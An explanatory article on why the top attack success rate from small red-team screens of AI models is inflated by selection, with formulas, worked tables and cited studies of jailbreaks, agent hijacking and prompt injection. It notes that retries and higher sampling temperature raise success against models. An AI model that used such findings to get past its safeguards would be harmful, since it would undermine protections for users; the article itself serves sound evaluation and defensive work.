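# Selection bias when reporting the worst-case attack from limited red-team screening runs

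## How a red-team screen works and why its top score is too high

Red teaming means attacking a system to learn how it fails. With AI models, the attackers try to draw out behaviour that the developer wants to prevent, such as giving harmful instructions, leaking private data or, where a model can operate software, taking actions that its user never asked for. Some red teams only look for examples, and one clear example is enough to prove that a failure can happen. Increasingly, red teams also report numbers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) describes how researchers use the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that succeed, to argue that one model is safer than another or one attack stronger than another.

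The headline number is often a worst case, the ASR of the most damaging attack the team found. If the team used the same few runs to pick that attack and to measure it, the number is too high on average. Picking the attack this way causes the excess, even when the team is honest and every measurement is sound.

### What a screen records

A red team seldom knows in advance which attack is strongest, so it begins with a screen, a first round in which many attacks each get a few runs. An attack is one fixed method or prompt strategy, usable on many tasks, for making the target misbehave. The target is the model or system under test in a stated configuration, because the same model may behave differently with other standing instructions or sampling settings. A task is one goal or scenario on which the team tries the attack, and a repetition is a further run of the same attack on the same task.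 A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another AI model, decides whether a run counts as a success.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a test with these parts. The target was an agent (a model that can use software tools) running on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each task gave the agent an ordinary errand in a simulated workplace, travel, messaging or banking environment, while the attack tried to divert it to a malicious goal. A run counted as a successful attack if the agent completed that goal.

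The product of a screen is a table of successes and failures. An invented one, with three attacks, five tasks and one run in each cell (1 for a success, 0 for a failure), might look like this:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| Attack B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 40% |
| Attack C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20% |

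Attack A has the highest measured rate, so it is the winner. With one run per cell, the share of successful runs equals the share of tasks with at least one success. The two can differ when cells are run several times, so a red team has to state which one it means.

Real screens are larger, but the top attack's lead can be just as small. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on the same 50 tasks against three small open-weight models. On one of those models, with a language model as judge, the best attack succeeded on 15 tasks (30%) and the runner-up on 11 (22%), while three attacks never succeeded. The attacks also differed in how many responses they could try per task, and Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that the differences in their table are statistically significant.

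### Why a second screen gives different numbers

If the team reran the screen with the same attacks and target, the success rates would change, partly because the tasks would be different. Any list of 50 tasks is a sample from the many that the team could have written, and an attack that works only on some kinds of task will look stronger or weaker depending on which tasks are drawn. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates this with an exam of 100 true-or-false questions, on which one model gets 50 right and another 52. Even if both models always give the same answer to the same question, the second is not reliably better, because for a model with an even chance on each question drawn, the number right has a standard deviation of 5 from the choice of questions alone. The paper is about benchmark scores, but the same arithmetic applies to attacks. If the 50 tasks were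 an independent random sample, the winner's 15 successes in the screen by Nguyen and colleagues would have a standard deviation of about 3.2 tasks, and the runner-up's 11 would have one almost as large, so a new draw of tasks could easily reverse the winner's lead of four.

The target model also adds randomness because it normally samples its output, so the same attack on the same task can fail once and succeed the next time. When CAISI repeated its attack attempts 25 times on each of five malicious goals, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Repetition would not have changed the rate if each goal had a fixed outcome, so some of the failures in the single-attempt figure were due to chance. In a small screen, an attack can therefore rank first because more of its runs happened to succeed in that round.

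An AI judge can also give the same material different scores. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), which sent the same material to the same AI judge repeatedly, attributes 44.7% of the variance in the scores to noise within a question and the rest to real differences between questions. The target's randomness may still be larger. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which held a panel of AI judges fixed, the variance from sampling new responses was 1.6 to 3.1 times the variance from running the judges again, depending on the model. Neither study involved attacks, and a yes-or-no verdict on a harmful response may be more or less consistent than a quality score, so a red team would have to measure this for its own judge.

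A judge can also make the same error in every run, which needs separate treatment. *CyclicJudge* (2026) splits the variance of benchmark scores into parts due to the scenario, the generated response and the judge. On one benchmark, the scenario was the largest source of variation in a single score, but differences between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance in the overall result at the default settings. This is probably because differences in scenario difficulty average out over a long list, while a single judge's leniency does not.

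In a study by Nguyen and colleagues, one attack type ranked first of eight, succeeding in 96.0% of cases, when the judge was a rule that looked for refusal phrases. It ranked last, at 2.7%, when the judge was a language model with written scoring instructions. The researchers read 50 of this attack's responses from one target and found that 31 merely restated the request. A second screen with the phrase-matching rule would have ranked the same attack first again. More runs will not expose this kind of error, because it comes from the judge. The selection effect, by contrast, concerns the part of a score that would change if the team repeated the screen.

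### Why the highest score is biased when the single scores are not

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, examined this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Their simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reprints in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, has three options that are each worth exactly zero. The analyst's estimates are independent and unbiased, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of one. Each estimate averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, all of which is error. With ten such options, the highest estimate averages 1.54.

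A red-team screen might test three attacks that each have a true success rate of 30%, running each attack once on every task in its own random set of 20. Each measured rate has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. The highest of the three measured rates will average about 39%, even though every attack's true rate is 30%.

It may seem odd that three unbiased scores can yield a biased one. The resolution is that "unbiased" describes an attack that someone names before looking at the results. If the team commits in advance to reporting attack B, then B's good and bad luck cancel out over many imagined screens. The winner is whichever attack did best, so its identity depends on the luck, and the screens in which B had bad luck are mostly screens in which the team reports something else. Smith and Winkler have an even smaller example that makes the counting visible. Take two options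 of equal value, each with an estimate that is either too high or too low by a fixed amount, with even odds. There are four equally likely combinations, and in three of them at least one estimate is too high. The analyst who reports the better-looking option therefore overstates its value three times out of four. (If the two errors always moved together, the excess would disappear. That matters for attacks which share the same tasks.)

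The result does not require equal options. Write S for a measured rate and T for a true rate, let *w* be the winner and let *b* be the candidate that is truly the best. Then

S<sub>w</sub> − T<sub>w</sub> ≥ S<sub>w</sub> − T<sub>b</sub> ≥ S<sub>b</sub> − T<sub>b</sub>.

The left-hand step holds because no candidate has a higher true rate than *b*, and the right-hand step holds because no candidate has a higher measured rate than *w*. The last quantity is the measurement error of *b*. It averages zero because the screen's results don't affect which attack is *b*. The winner's error is at least as large every time, so it averages zero or more. It averages more than zero whenever some other candidate has a chance of outscoring *b*.

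Smith and Winkler called this the optimizer's curse. The older name, winner's curse, comes from auctions. Thaler (1988) credits the idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three Atlantic Richfield engineers who wrote in 1971 about bidding for oil drilling rights. Companies whose estimates of the oil were right on average would still overpay for the tracts they won, because the company with the most inflated estimate tended to make the highest bid.

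*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the auction term to measured scores, in procedures where an AI system repeatedly adopts whichever proposed change to itself measured best. The paper also includes a case with only one proposed change. The change makes the system worse by some amount *e*, the measurement has a standard deviation of *e*, and the procedure accepts the change only if the measured effect is positive. When the change is accepted, the measurement is too high by about 1.53*e* on average. A red team that tries one attack and reports it only if its success rate exceeds a threshold is subject to the same bias.

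Gelman (2026) argues in *The optimizer's curse* that picking the top scorer may still be a good decision, and that the mistake is to treat the winning estimate as a forecast. If all attacks had the same number of runs and nothing else is known about them, the attack with the highest measured rate is the natural one to investigate further, but its measured rate is a poor guide to what the investigation will find.

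### Three errors in a worst-case claim

A sentence such as "the worst attack succeeded 45% of the time" can mislead in three ways, which people often confuse. For example, the attack that scored 45% might have a true success rate of 33%, another attack in the same pool might have a true rate of 40% but have scored lower in the screen by chance, and an attack that nobody on the team thought of might succeed 70% of the time.

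The winner's score is then 12 points above the winner's true rate. This gap, the inflation, overstates the risk. The team has also picked the wrong candidate. The strongest candidate's true rate is 7 points higher than the winner's, and this difference is the selection loss. The team has also missed the 70% attack altogether. The selection loss and the missed attack both make the target look safer than it is.

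In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) separate inflation from selection loss for online A/B tests, in which a company tries out versions of a product and keeps the best. They show that inflation minus selection loss always equals the winner's score minus the true rate of the strongest candidate in the pool, which in the example is 12 − 7 = 5 points. By the inequality above, this difference is never negative on average, so the uncorrected top score tends to exceed even the strongest candidate's true rate. Once the team measures its winner again on new tasks and gets an unbiased estimate of 33%, the inflation is gone but the selection loss remains, so the new figure understates what the strongest candidate could do.

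The two errors do not rise and fall together. Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected figures for three options with evenly spaced true values, where each estimate has a standard deviation of one. When the true values are identical, inflation is at its largest, 0.85, and selection loss is zero because no choice is wrong. When they are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and the winner's score is too high by 0.54. A wrong pick is then worse than the best option by at least one standard deviation, so the average selection loss is at least 0.27. When they are two apart, the analyst is right 92% of the time and inflation falls to 0.21. (Because of a simulation error, the 2006 paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 instead of 0.54 and 0.21, and Ben-Haim reprints the wrong figures.) A screen of near-equal attacks can therefore produce a badly inflated score even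 though the team loses almost nothing by its choice of attack.

A screen can also miss a stronger attack entirely, which is a separate problem because the table of results doesn't show what is missing. CAISI found that the strongest existing attack it tried on the Claude-based agent succeeded 11% of the time. It then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks for that model, using a random part of the workplace tasks, and tested them on held-out tasks that had not been used in development. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. CAISI does not report how many new attacks it compared or whether it chose the strongest by its held-out score, so the 81% may be somewhat inflated, but luck is unlikely to explain a 70-point gap. Removing all statistical error from the 11% estimate would not have shown readers what a determined attacker could do.

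Testing more candidate attacks makes a screen less likely to miss a strong one, and the pool of candidates can become very large. CAISI has also helped to analyse a public competition in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attack attempts against 13 models. Many of those attempts were probably variants or repeats, so the number of distinct attacks was presumably much smaller. Each added candidate might be the strong attack that the screen would otherwise have missed, but it might also be a mediocre one that scores well by luck. With only a few runs per attack, it is impossible to distinguish the two from the table of results alone.

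## Deciding what the reported number should measure

A red team must decide which true rate it wants to know before it can estimate inflation. In the invented five-task screen, Attack A succeeded on three tasks, so the team might report that "the worst-case attack succeeds 60% of the time". This could describe one run of Attack A on a new task, an attacker who retries Attack A several times, or an attacker who tries all three attacks on every task. Together, the three attacks succeeded only on those same three tasks, so their combined rate is also 60%. A reader who only wants to know whether the target ever misbehaves doesn't need a percentage.

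### Four quantities behind one percentage

Here *p<sub>a</sub>*(*t*) is the probability that one run of attack *a* on task *t* really succeeds, E is the average over all the tasks the team cares about, and ∏ is the product over every attack in the pool. The screen includes only a sample of those tasks.

| What the number measures | Formula | A decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot rate of one fixed attack | E[*p<sub>a</sub>*(*t*)] | Comparing two attacks, or two versions of a target, on equal terms |
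| At-least-once rate of one fixed attack over *k* runs | E[1 − (1 − *p<sub>a</sub>*(*t*))<sup>*k*</sup>] | Setting how many tries a user gets before the system blocks them |
| Share of tasks broken by any attack in the pool, one run each | E[1 − ∏<sub>*a*</sub>(1 − *p<sub>a</sub>*(*t*))] | Finding which tasks need better protection |
| Existence of a failure | *p<sub>a</sub>*(*t*) > 0 for some *a* and *t* | Judging a claim that the failure cannot happen |

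The one-shot rate is suitable when a failed attempt would set the attacker back, perhaps because the first blocked attempt closes the account. If the attacker can retry unnoticed, the at-least-once rate fits better, with *k* set to the number of tries the attacker would have in practice, not the number the test budget allowed. The two middle formulas assume that runs on the same task are independent, which is wrong for an attack that is adjusted after failed tries.

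The existence row carries no rate, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming of this kind from their criticism of success rates.

These quantities can differ greatly on the same data. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) analyses a public competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents violate policies. Just over 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. Yet the participants achieved every target behaviour at least once on each of the 22 models, so the success rate is 100% when counted by behaviour and model.

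Even the 3.4% depends on what counts as an attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which covers the 13-model competition that CAISI helped to analyse, distinguishes chats from submissions. Participants saw how the agent responded in a chat before choosing whether to submit the attack for judging. They presumably submitted mostly attacks that seemed to have worked, so the rate per submission would be higher than the rate per chat.

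*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) proposes a stricter definition, under which an attack succeeds on a task only if all *k* evaluations return a harmful verdict. In the paper's experiments, raising *k* from 1 to 10 lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. The paper concludes that single-verdict rates are biased upwards, but the stricter rule seems instead to measure a different quantity, the attack's reliability. For example, an attack that works half the time on every task has a one-shot success rate of 50%, a 99.9% chance of working at least once in ten independent runs, and a 0.1% chance of working in all ten.

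### How retries change a success rate

At-least-once rates rise quickly with the number of runs, even when each run is very unlikely to succeed. If one run has a 1% chance of success on some task, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent runs is 1 − 0.99<sup>392</sup>, or about 98%.

The number 392 comes from a comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticize. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that their attack succeeded on 89% of tasks against Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, while an established attack succeeded on 31%. They collected 392 responses per task for theirs, eight under each of 49 sampling settings. A scoring model then picked the most promising response and a judge evaluated it. They collected only one response per task for the established attack. The 89% is therefore close to an at-least-once rate over 392 runs, while the 31% is a one-shot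 rate. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. They suggest that a fairer test would have given the established attack 392 tries as well, using the prompt variants it had already produced during its search.

They also reran the experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat, with the same 100 tasks and 49 responses per task under every setting. On the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's sampling is), but the at-least-once rate over 49 runs rose with temperature. Huang and colleagues had claimed that some settings make the model more vulnerable. On the 13B model, most of the apparent effect came from counting the best of many responses, though the 7B model's one-shot rate rose more clearly.

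Two settings can have the same one-shot rate and very different at-least-once rates, because the at-least-once rate depends on how success is spread over the tasks. Suppose an attack always works on 20 of 100 tasks and never on the other 80. Its one-shot rate is 20%, and retrying won't break any more tasks. If the attack instead works one time in five on every task, the one-shot rate is still 20%, but 49 runs would break practically all of them. Higher temperatures moved Llama 2 some way from the first pattern towards the second. Success became less likely on many tasks, while more tasks went from a practically zero chance to a slightly larger one.

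For the same reason, a team should not expect 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> to give the right answer when *p* is an average one-shot rate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from the security firm Gray Swan's benchmark of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that the model reads. Strong ones got past the safeguards of Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every case had the same 4.7% chance and the attempts were independent, the formula would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The large shortfall at 100 suggests that some cases almost never succeed, even with many retries. Predicting the figure for 100 attempts from a handful of runs is even harder, and depends on how the team divides its runs between tasks and repetitions.

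Mismatched attempt counts can also hide a real difference between targets. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0% of cases and against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0%. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, so comparing that rate with the 15-attempt rate for Opus 5 could make the two models seem about equally robust.

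Retries alone can do about as well as an elaborate attack. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attacks on eight models and counted the best of roughly 50 tries for each attack, but gave the unmodified prompts only one try. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unmodified prompts 50 tries on Llama 2 7B Chat and got an at-least-once rate of 0.83. The strongest of the 17 attacks scored 0.88 on that model, and most of the others scored below 0.6. The 0.83 and 0.88 are not strictly comparable because Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge. They also sampled at a temperature of 2.0, the highest they tried. Still, anyone who reports an attack at its best of 50 should show that it beats 50 repetitions of the plain request.

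Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar effect at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. With one response to each of 50 unmodified requests, Llama 2 7B produced no successes under any of their three judges. With 100 responses per request, their language-model judge found at least one success for half of the requests. In what they call an informal manual check, the share was about 42%.

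Changing the attempt budget can even reverse a ranking. On another small model, Vicuna 7B, Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack built on a fixed template with one that rewrites its prompt over several rounds. The template attack had one response per task and scored 32%, while the rewriting attack could generate up to 25 and scored 64%. When they allowed each attack at most five candidate responses, the template attack rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. The second set-up also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment, so it is unclear how much of either gap is due to chance. But a red team picking its worst-case attack from these results would have picked the rewriting attack under the first set-up and the template attack under the second.

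### The judge's errors are part of the measured rate

The formulas in the table refer to real successes, while a screen records what the judge called a success. For single runs, Chouldechova and colleagues give the link between the two:

measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate).

This is the average measured rate, before any luck from selection. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge recognises. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that the judge wrongly counts as successes. In one of their examples, two targets both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge classifies about 80% of each target's responses correctly. But the measured rate is 60% for one target, where the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 30%, and 46% for the other, where the TPR is 76% and the FPR is 16%. Equal overall accuracy therefore doesn't make two measured rates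 comparable. The same applies to two attacks on one target, because one attack's responses may be harder for the judge to classify.

False positives matter most when real successes are rare. If the true rate is 1%, the TPR 90% and the FPR 3%, the measured rate is 3.9%, and about three quarters of the recorded successes are mistakes. Retries make this worse. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge which wrongly accepts 1% of failures, independently each time, would count 39.5% of tasks as broken after 50 tries each, even if every try had failed. A team that reports an at-least-once rate should therefore test its judge on the whole procedure, retries included, and not only on single responses. (A team that also uses the judge to choose its attack risks choosing one that fools the judge.)

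In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight judges the same responses to measure how much the judges differ. The responses came from one attack on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, with 520 tasks for each model. The first author also labelled all 1,040 responses by hand, which put the success rates at 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. The eight judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Llama 2 looked more vulnerable under one classifier (4.4% against 1.9% for Llama 3), while Llama 3 looked more vulnerable under a commercial moderation tool (7.7% against 3.5% for Llama 2). Only the second difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

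The moderation tool also shows that a judge can produce a plausible total when its false positives offset its false negatives. The tool flagged 58 of the 1,040 responses and the human annotator flagged 48, but only 13 responses were on both lists. The tool's TPR was therefore about 27% and its FPR about 4.5%. Wan and colleagues treat the human labels as a reference point, not as the truth, because they come from one person, but a different annotator's labels would be unlikely to remove so much disagreement.

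Some disagreement between judges comes from different definitions of success rather than from error. A judge that checks whether the target refused will count a useless answer as a success, but a judge that checks for real-world harm would reject it. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harmfulness and only five developed their own. The success rate also depends on the cutoff on the rating scale. When Wan and colleagues applied two cutoffs to the same one-to-five ratings, the success rate was 4.6% if scores of three or higher counted and 1.3% if only fives did.

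Which judge is more lenient can depend on the attack. The attack type that Nguyen and colleagues measured at 96.0% with the refusal-phrase rule and 2.7% with a language-model judge scored 62.7% with a trained classifier. For another attack, the same classifier found no successes, while the language-model judge gave a rate of 37.3%. A report of the worst-case rate has to name the judge, because the choice of judge can change which attack is the worst case.

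The choice of tasks can also undermine the number. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% for political requests against two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and found only one where complying would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy. Of the other nine, seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless.

### Reporting a whole family of attacks

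Many attacks have settings, such as a template or a number of rounds, and each combination of settings is in effect a separate candidate in the pool. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that papers should report the success rate of every combination tried, not only the best, and add two summaries. The first is a measure of spread, (best − mean) / best, which is zero if all combinations do equally well. The second is the union, the share of tasks on which at least one combination succeeded.

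Their first case is an attack with three templates and up to three rounds of refinement, tried on 100 tasks against the open-weight model Mistral-7B. The best template broke 69% of the tasks after three rounds, the mean over all nine combinations was 39.7%, and the three templates together broke 88%. For an attack with 36 settings on the same model, the best setting broke 81% of the tasks and the mean was 15.9%, but every task was broken by at least one setting. On the more resistant Llama 3.1 8B, the best of these 36 settings broke only 17% of the tasks, but together they broke 43%. A defender who looked only at the 17% would badly underestimate an attacker willing to try every setting.

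Maple and colleagues read the gap between the best template's 69% and the three templates' combined 88% as a sign that different templates break different tasks. That may be partly true, but three templates also mean three tries. After three rounds, the individual templates had scored 53%, 55% and 69%. If they had succeeded independently of one another, together they would have broken about 93% of tasks, so their successes overlapped somewhat more than those of unrelated attacks would. Running the best template three times might also have raised its 69% considerably. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 19-point gain comes from variety and how much from repetition.

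One weakness of the spread measure is that it depends on how many poor settings a team includes. In the second case on Mistral-7B, 15 of the 36 settings never succeeded. Leaving them out would raise the mean to about 27% and lower the spread from 0.80 to 0.66 without any change to the attack. Chance also raises the spread, because the formula uses the top score from a screen as the best rate. In the earlier example of three equally strong attacks, where the top score averages 39% against a true rate of 30%, the spread would be roughly 0.23 instead of zero. The full list of settings and rates is probably the most useful part of the proposal, since readers can recompute everything else from it except the union, which needs the results for each task.

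### The objection that attackers choose their best attempt too

A red team might reply that a worst case should be a maximum. Real attackers try many things and keep what works, so lowering the top score to allow for luck could seem to understate the risk. Maple and colleagues consider a version of this the strongest argument against their proposal. They accept that the best setting's rate is meaningful and answer only that it misses the tasks that other settings would break. They don't discuss whether the best measured rate is too high.

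The objection is right about retries. If an attacker runs an attack ten times on a task and needs one success, the lucky run does the damage, and its luck belongs in the number. The at-least-once rate includes that luck by definition, and a red team can estimate it without bias. The team runs the attack *n* times on a task, where *n* is at least *k*, and counts the successes, *c*. The estimate for that task is

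1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. The fraction is the share of all such choices that contain no success, and averaging the estimates over tasks gives the at-least-once rate. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses this estimator, which it credits to Chen and colleagues (2021). Its simulations also show that putting the measured one-shot rate into 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> gives a biased answer, even for a single task. With two successes in ten runs and *k* = 5, the unbiased estimate is 78% and the shortcut gives 67%. The shortcut is too low on average, because the formula's curve flattens as *p* grows, so an overestimate of *p* adds less than an equal underestimate takes away.

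The share of tasks broken by any attack in the pool causes no selection problem either. If the team fixes the pool in advance and draws the tasks at random, it can count the tasks on which at least one attack worked, because it never selects a single attack as the strongest.

The top score in a screen partly reflects luck that won't carry over to new tasks. In the same example, an attacker who runs the winner once on a new task succeeds 30% of the time. An attacker who runs all three attacks on that task succeeds about 66% of the time, if the three succeed independently. Neither rate matches the 39% that the top score suggests. An attacker who chooses a method by testing a few candidates has the same problem as the red team, and should expect the chosen method to do worse in use than in testing.

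Chouldechova and colleagues separate the two ideas in their list of quantities that researchers have called the attack success rate. For a pool fixed in advance, and with S<sub>*a*</sub> for the measured rate of attack *a*, they amount to

max<sub>*a*</sub> E[*p<sub>a</sub>*(*t*)] and E[max<sub>*a*</sub> S<sub>*a*</sub>].

The left-hand expression is the true rate of the strongest candidate. The right-hand expression is the average top score over repeated screens, and with an accurate judge it is at least as large as the true rate. It also shrinks towards the true rate as the team tests each attack on more tasks, even though the target and the attackers haven't changed, so it is a poor description of the threat.

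A top score is not inflated if the team claims nothing beyond the test itself. "Attack A succeeded on 12 of these 20 tasks" remains true whatever a second screen finds. The score becomes misleading when readers take it as a forecast for other tasks. If the team is mainly worried about an attacker who keeps trying, it should choose a realistic *k* and report the at-least-once rate over *k* attempts, which may well be higher than the inflated top score.

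## Estimating how far the top score is inflated

Before running anything, a team can estimate how inflated its top score will be. In the simplest case, all the attacks are equally strong, so the top-scoring attack's lead is entirely due to luck.

### Twenty equally strong attacks

Suppose a team screens 20 attacks that each have a one-shot success rate of 30%. It runs each attack once on its own random set of ten tasks, so the attacks' results are independent. On average, an attack succeeds on three of its ten tasks.

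The number of successes for one attack follows a binomial distribution. For example, an attack has a 95.3% chance of succeeding on at most five tasks. The top score is five or less only if all 20 attacks score five or less, and the chance of that is 0.953<sup>20</sup>, or about 38%. The same calculation for other scores gives this table.

| Successes out of 10 | Chance that one attack scores this or less | Chance that all 20 do | Chance that at least one scores more |
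|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.0% | 0.02% | 99.98% |
| 4 | 85.0% | 3.9% | 96.1% |
| 5 | 95.3% | 37.9% | 62.1% |
| 6 | 98.9% | 80.8% | 19.2% |
| 7 | 99.8% | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| 8 | 99.99% | 99.7% | 0.3% |

The expected top score is the sum of the last column over all scores from 0 to 9. (For 0, 1 and 2 the entry is practically 100%.) In general, with *K* attacks and *n* tasks,

expected top score = (1/*n*) × Σ (1 − F(*x*)<sup>*K*</sup>), summed over *x* = 0, …, *n* − 1,

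where F(*x*) is the chance that one attack succeeds on at most *x* tasks. The sum here is 5.81 successes, so the top score averages about 58%. The inflation is 28 points, almost as large as the true rate itself.

A normal approximation gets close with less work:

inflation ≈ *m* × *s*, with *s* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Here *p* is the true rate, *s* is the standard error of one attack's measured rate, and *m* is the expected maximum of *K* independent draws from a standard normal distribution. In the example, *s* is 14.5 points and *m* is 1.87, which inflates the top score by 27 points, to 57%.

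*m* has no simple exact formula, but Chen and Tyler (1999) found that Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.5264<sup>1/*K*</sup>) comes very close, where Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It gives 1.86 for 20 attacks. For a more exact value, *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) has a few lines of Python that compute the expected gap between the highest and lowest draws, which is twice *m*. The common shortcut √(2 ln *K*) is best avoided because it gives 2.45 for 20 attacks, overstating the inflation by almost a third.

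The next table gives the inflation in percentage points for other screens in which every attack has a true rate of 30%.

| Attacks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks | 50 tasks | 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| 20 | 28 | 20 | 12 | 9 |
| 100 | 38 | 27 | 17 | 12 |

Raising the number of attacks from 20 to 100 increases the inflation by only about a third, because *m* grows slowly. Cutting the number of tasks from 100 to ten roughly triples it. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves that in large samples this kind of bias falls with the square root of the number of observations, for any noise distribution with finite variance. A team therefore needs four times as many tasks to halve the inflation.

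An ordinary 90% confidence interval contains the winner's true rate in only 38% of screens, those where the top score is five or less out of ten. If the winner succeeds on six tasks, the interval starts at about 30% or 35%, depending on the method, and just excludes the true rate. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated the same problem with normally distributed scores. In their simulations, the 90% interval for the winner contained its true value less than 1% of the time when the candidates were all equal, 78% when the differences between them were medium, and 89% when they were large.

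### When some attacks really are stronger

In most pools some attacks are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose the true rates are normally distributed with mean 30% and standard deviation *t*. The measured rates also contain noise with standard deviation *s*, so their standard deviation is √(*t*² + *s*²). On average, the top score will be *m* times that amount above the pool's mean.

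How much of that lead is real depends on how much of the spread is real. On average, a share *t*²/(*t*² + *s*²) of any attack's measured lead reflects its strength and the rest is noise. Multiplying the winner's average lead by the noise share gives

inflation = *m* × *s*²/√(*t*² + *s*²).

With 20 attacks, ten tasks and a *t* of 10 points, the averages are as follows.

| Quantity | Formula | Value |
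|---|---|---|
| Top score | 30 + *m*√(*t*² + *s*²) | 63% |
| Winner's true rate | 30 + *m* × *t*²/√(*t*² + *s*²) | 41% |
| Strongest candidate's true rate | 30 + *m* × *t* | 49% |

The inflation is 22 points and the selection loss is 8. Their difference, 14 points, equals the gap between the top score and the strongest candidate's true rate, as the identity from Berman and colleagues implies. The real differences between candidates raised the top score from 57% to 63% and lowered the inflation from 27 points to 22.

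If the noise stays the same, real differences between attacks can't raise the inflation above what it would be if all the attacks were equally strong. This is because the winner's error is never larger than the largest error in the pool, and when attacks are equally strong, the winner is the one with the largest error. Small differences reduce the inflation only slightly. In the corrected table from Smith and Winkler, the inflation is 0.78 standard errors for three options spaced 0.4 standard errors apart, compared with 0.85 for three identical options. In a ten-task screen, that spacing would be about 6 points.

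The team can estimate *t* from the screen. The variance of the measured rates across attacks should be about *t*² + *s*², so subtracting *s*² leaves an estimate of *t*². To estimate only the inflation, the team can skip the subtraction and divide *m* × *s*² by the standard deviation of the measured rates. With 20 attacks, the variance of the measured rates will typically be off by about a third in either direction. In the example, errors of that size put the estimated inflation between about 19 and 27 points, which is imprecise but still useful.

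The best test of this formula used prompts rather than attacks. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* had language models repeatedly write four new versions of their own instructions. The researchers scored each version on 600 further items, picked the best version in each round using one part of those items, and measured its lead over the round's average on the other part. With 16 items for picking, only 1% to 51% of the measured lead was real, depending on the setting. Across nine settings and between 8 and 256 items for picking, the normal formula's prediction of this share was off by 0.064 on average. The error fell to 0.034 when the researchers replaced the normal distribution with the actual distribution of effects.

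### Where the normal model goes wrong

The normal approximation overstates the inflation when true rates are close to 100%, because it allows measured rates above 100%. If 20 attacks each have a true rate of 95% and run on ten tasks, the approximation puts the top score at 108%. At least one attack will almost certainly succeed on all ten tasks, which makes the top score 100% and the inflation 5 points instead of the predicted 13.

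Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, found the same error in scores from language models and simple classifiers. In three of their pools, each pool had eight candidates, all more than 95% accurate, and each candidate was tested on its own set of eight items. The normal model predicted that the top score in these pools would exceed the best candidate's accuracy by 7.6 to 7.9 points, but the actual excess was 2.1 to 2.4 points.

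For a well-defended target, the normal approximation is more likely to make the opposite error and understate the top score. Suppose 20 attacks each have a true success rate of 2%. On ten tasks, the normal approximation gives a top score of 10.3%, while the binomial sum gives 12.8%. The distribution of successes has a long upper tail when successes are rare, and the maximum comes from that tail. The binomial formula takes only a few lines of code, so there is little reason to use the normal approximation when successes are rare or the task list is very short.

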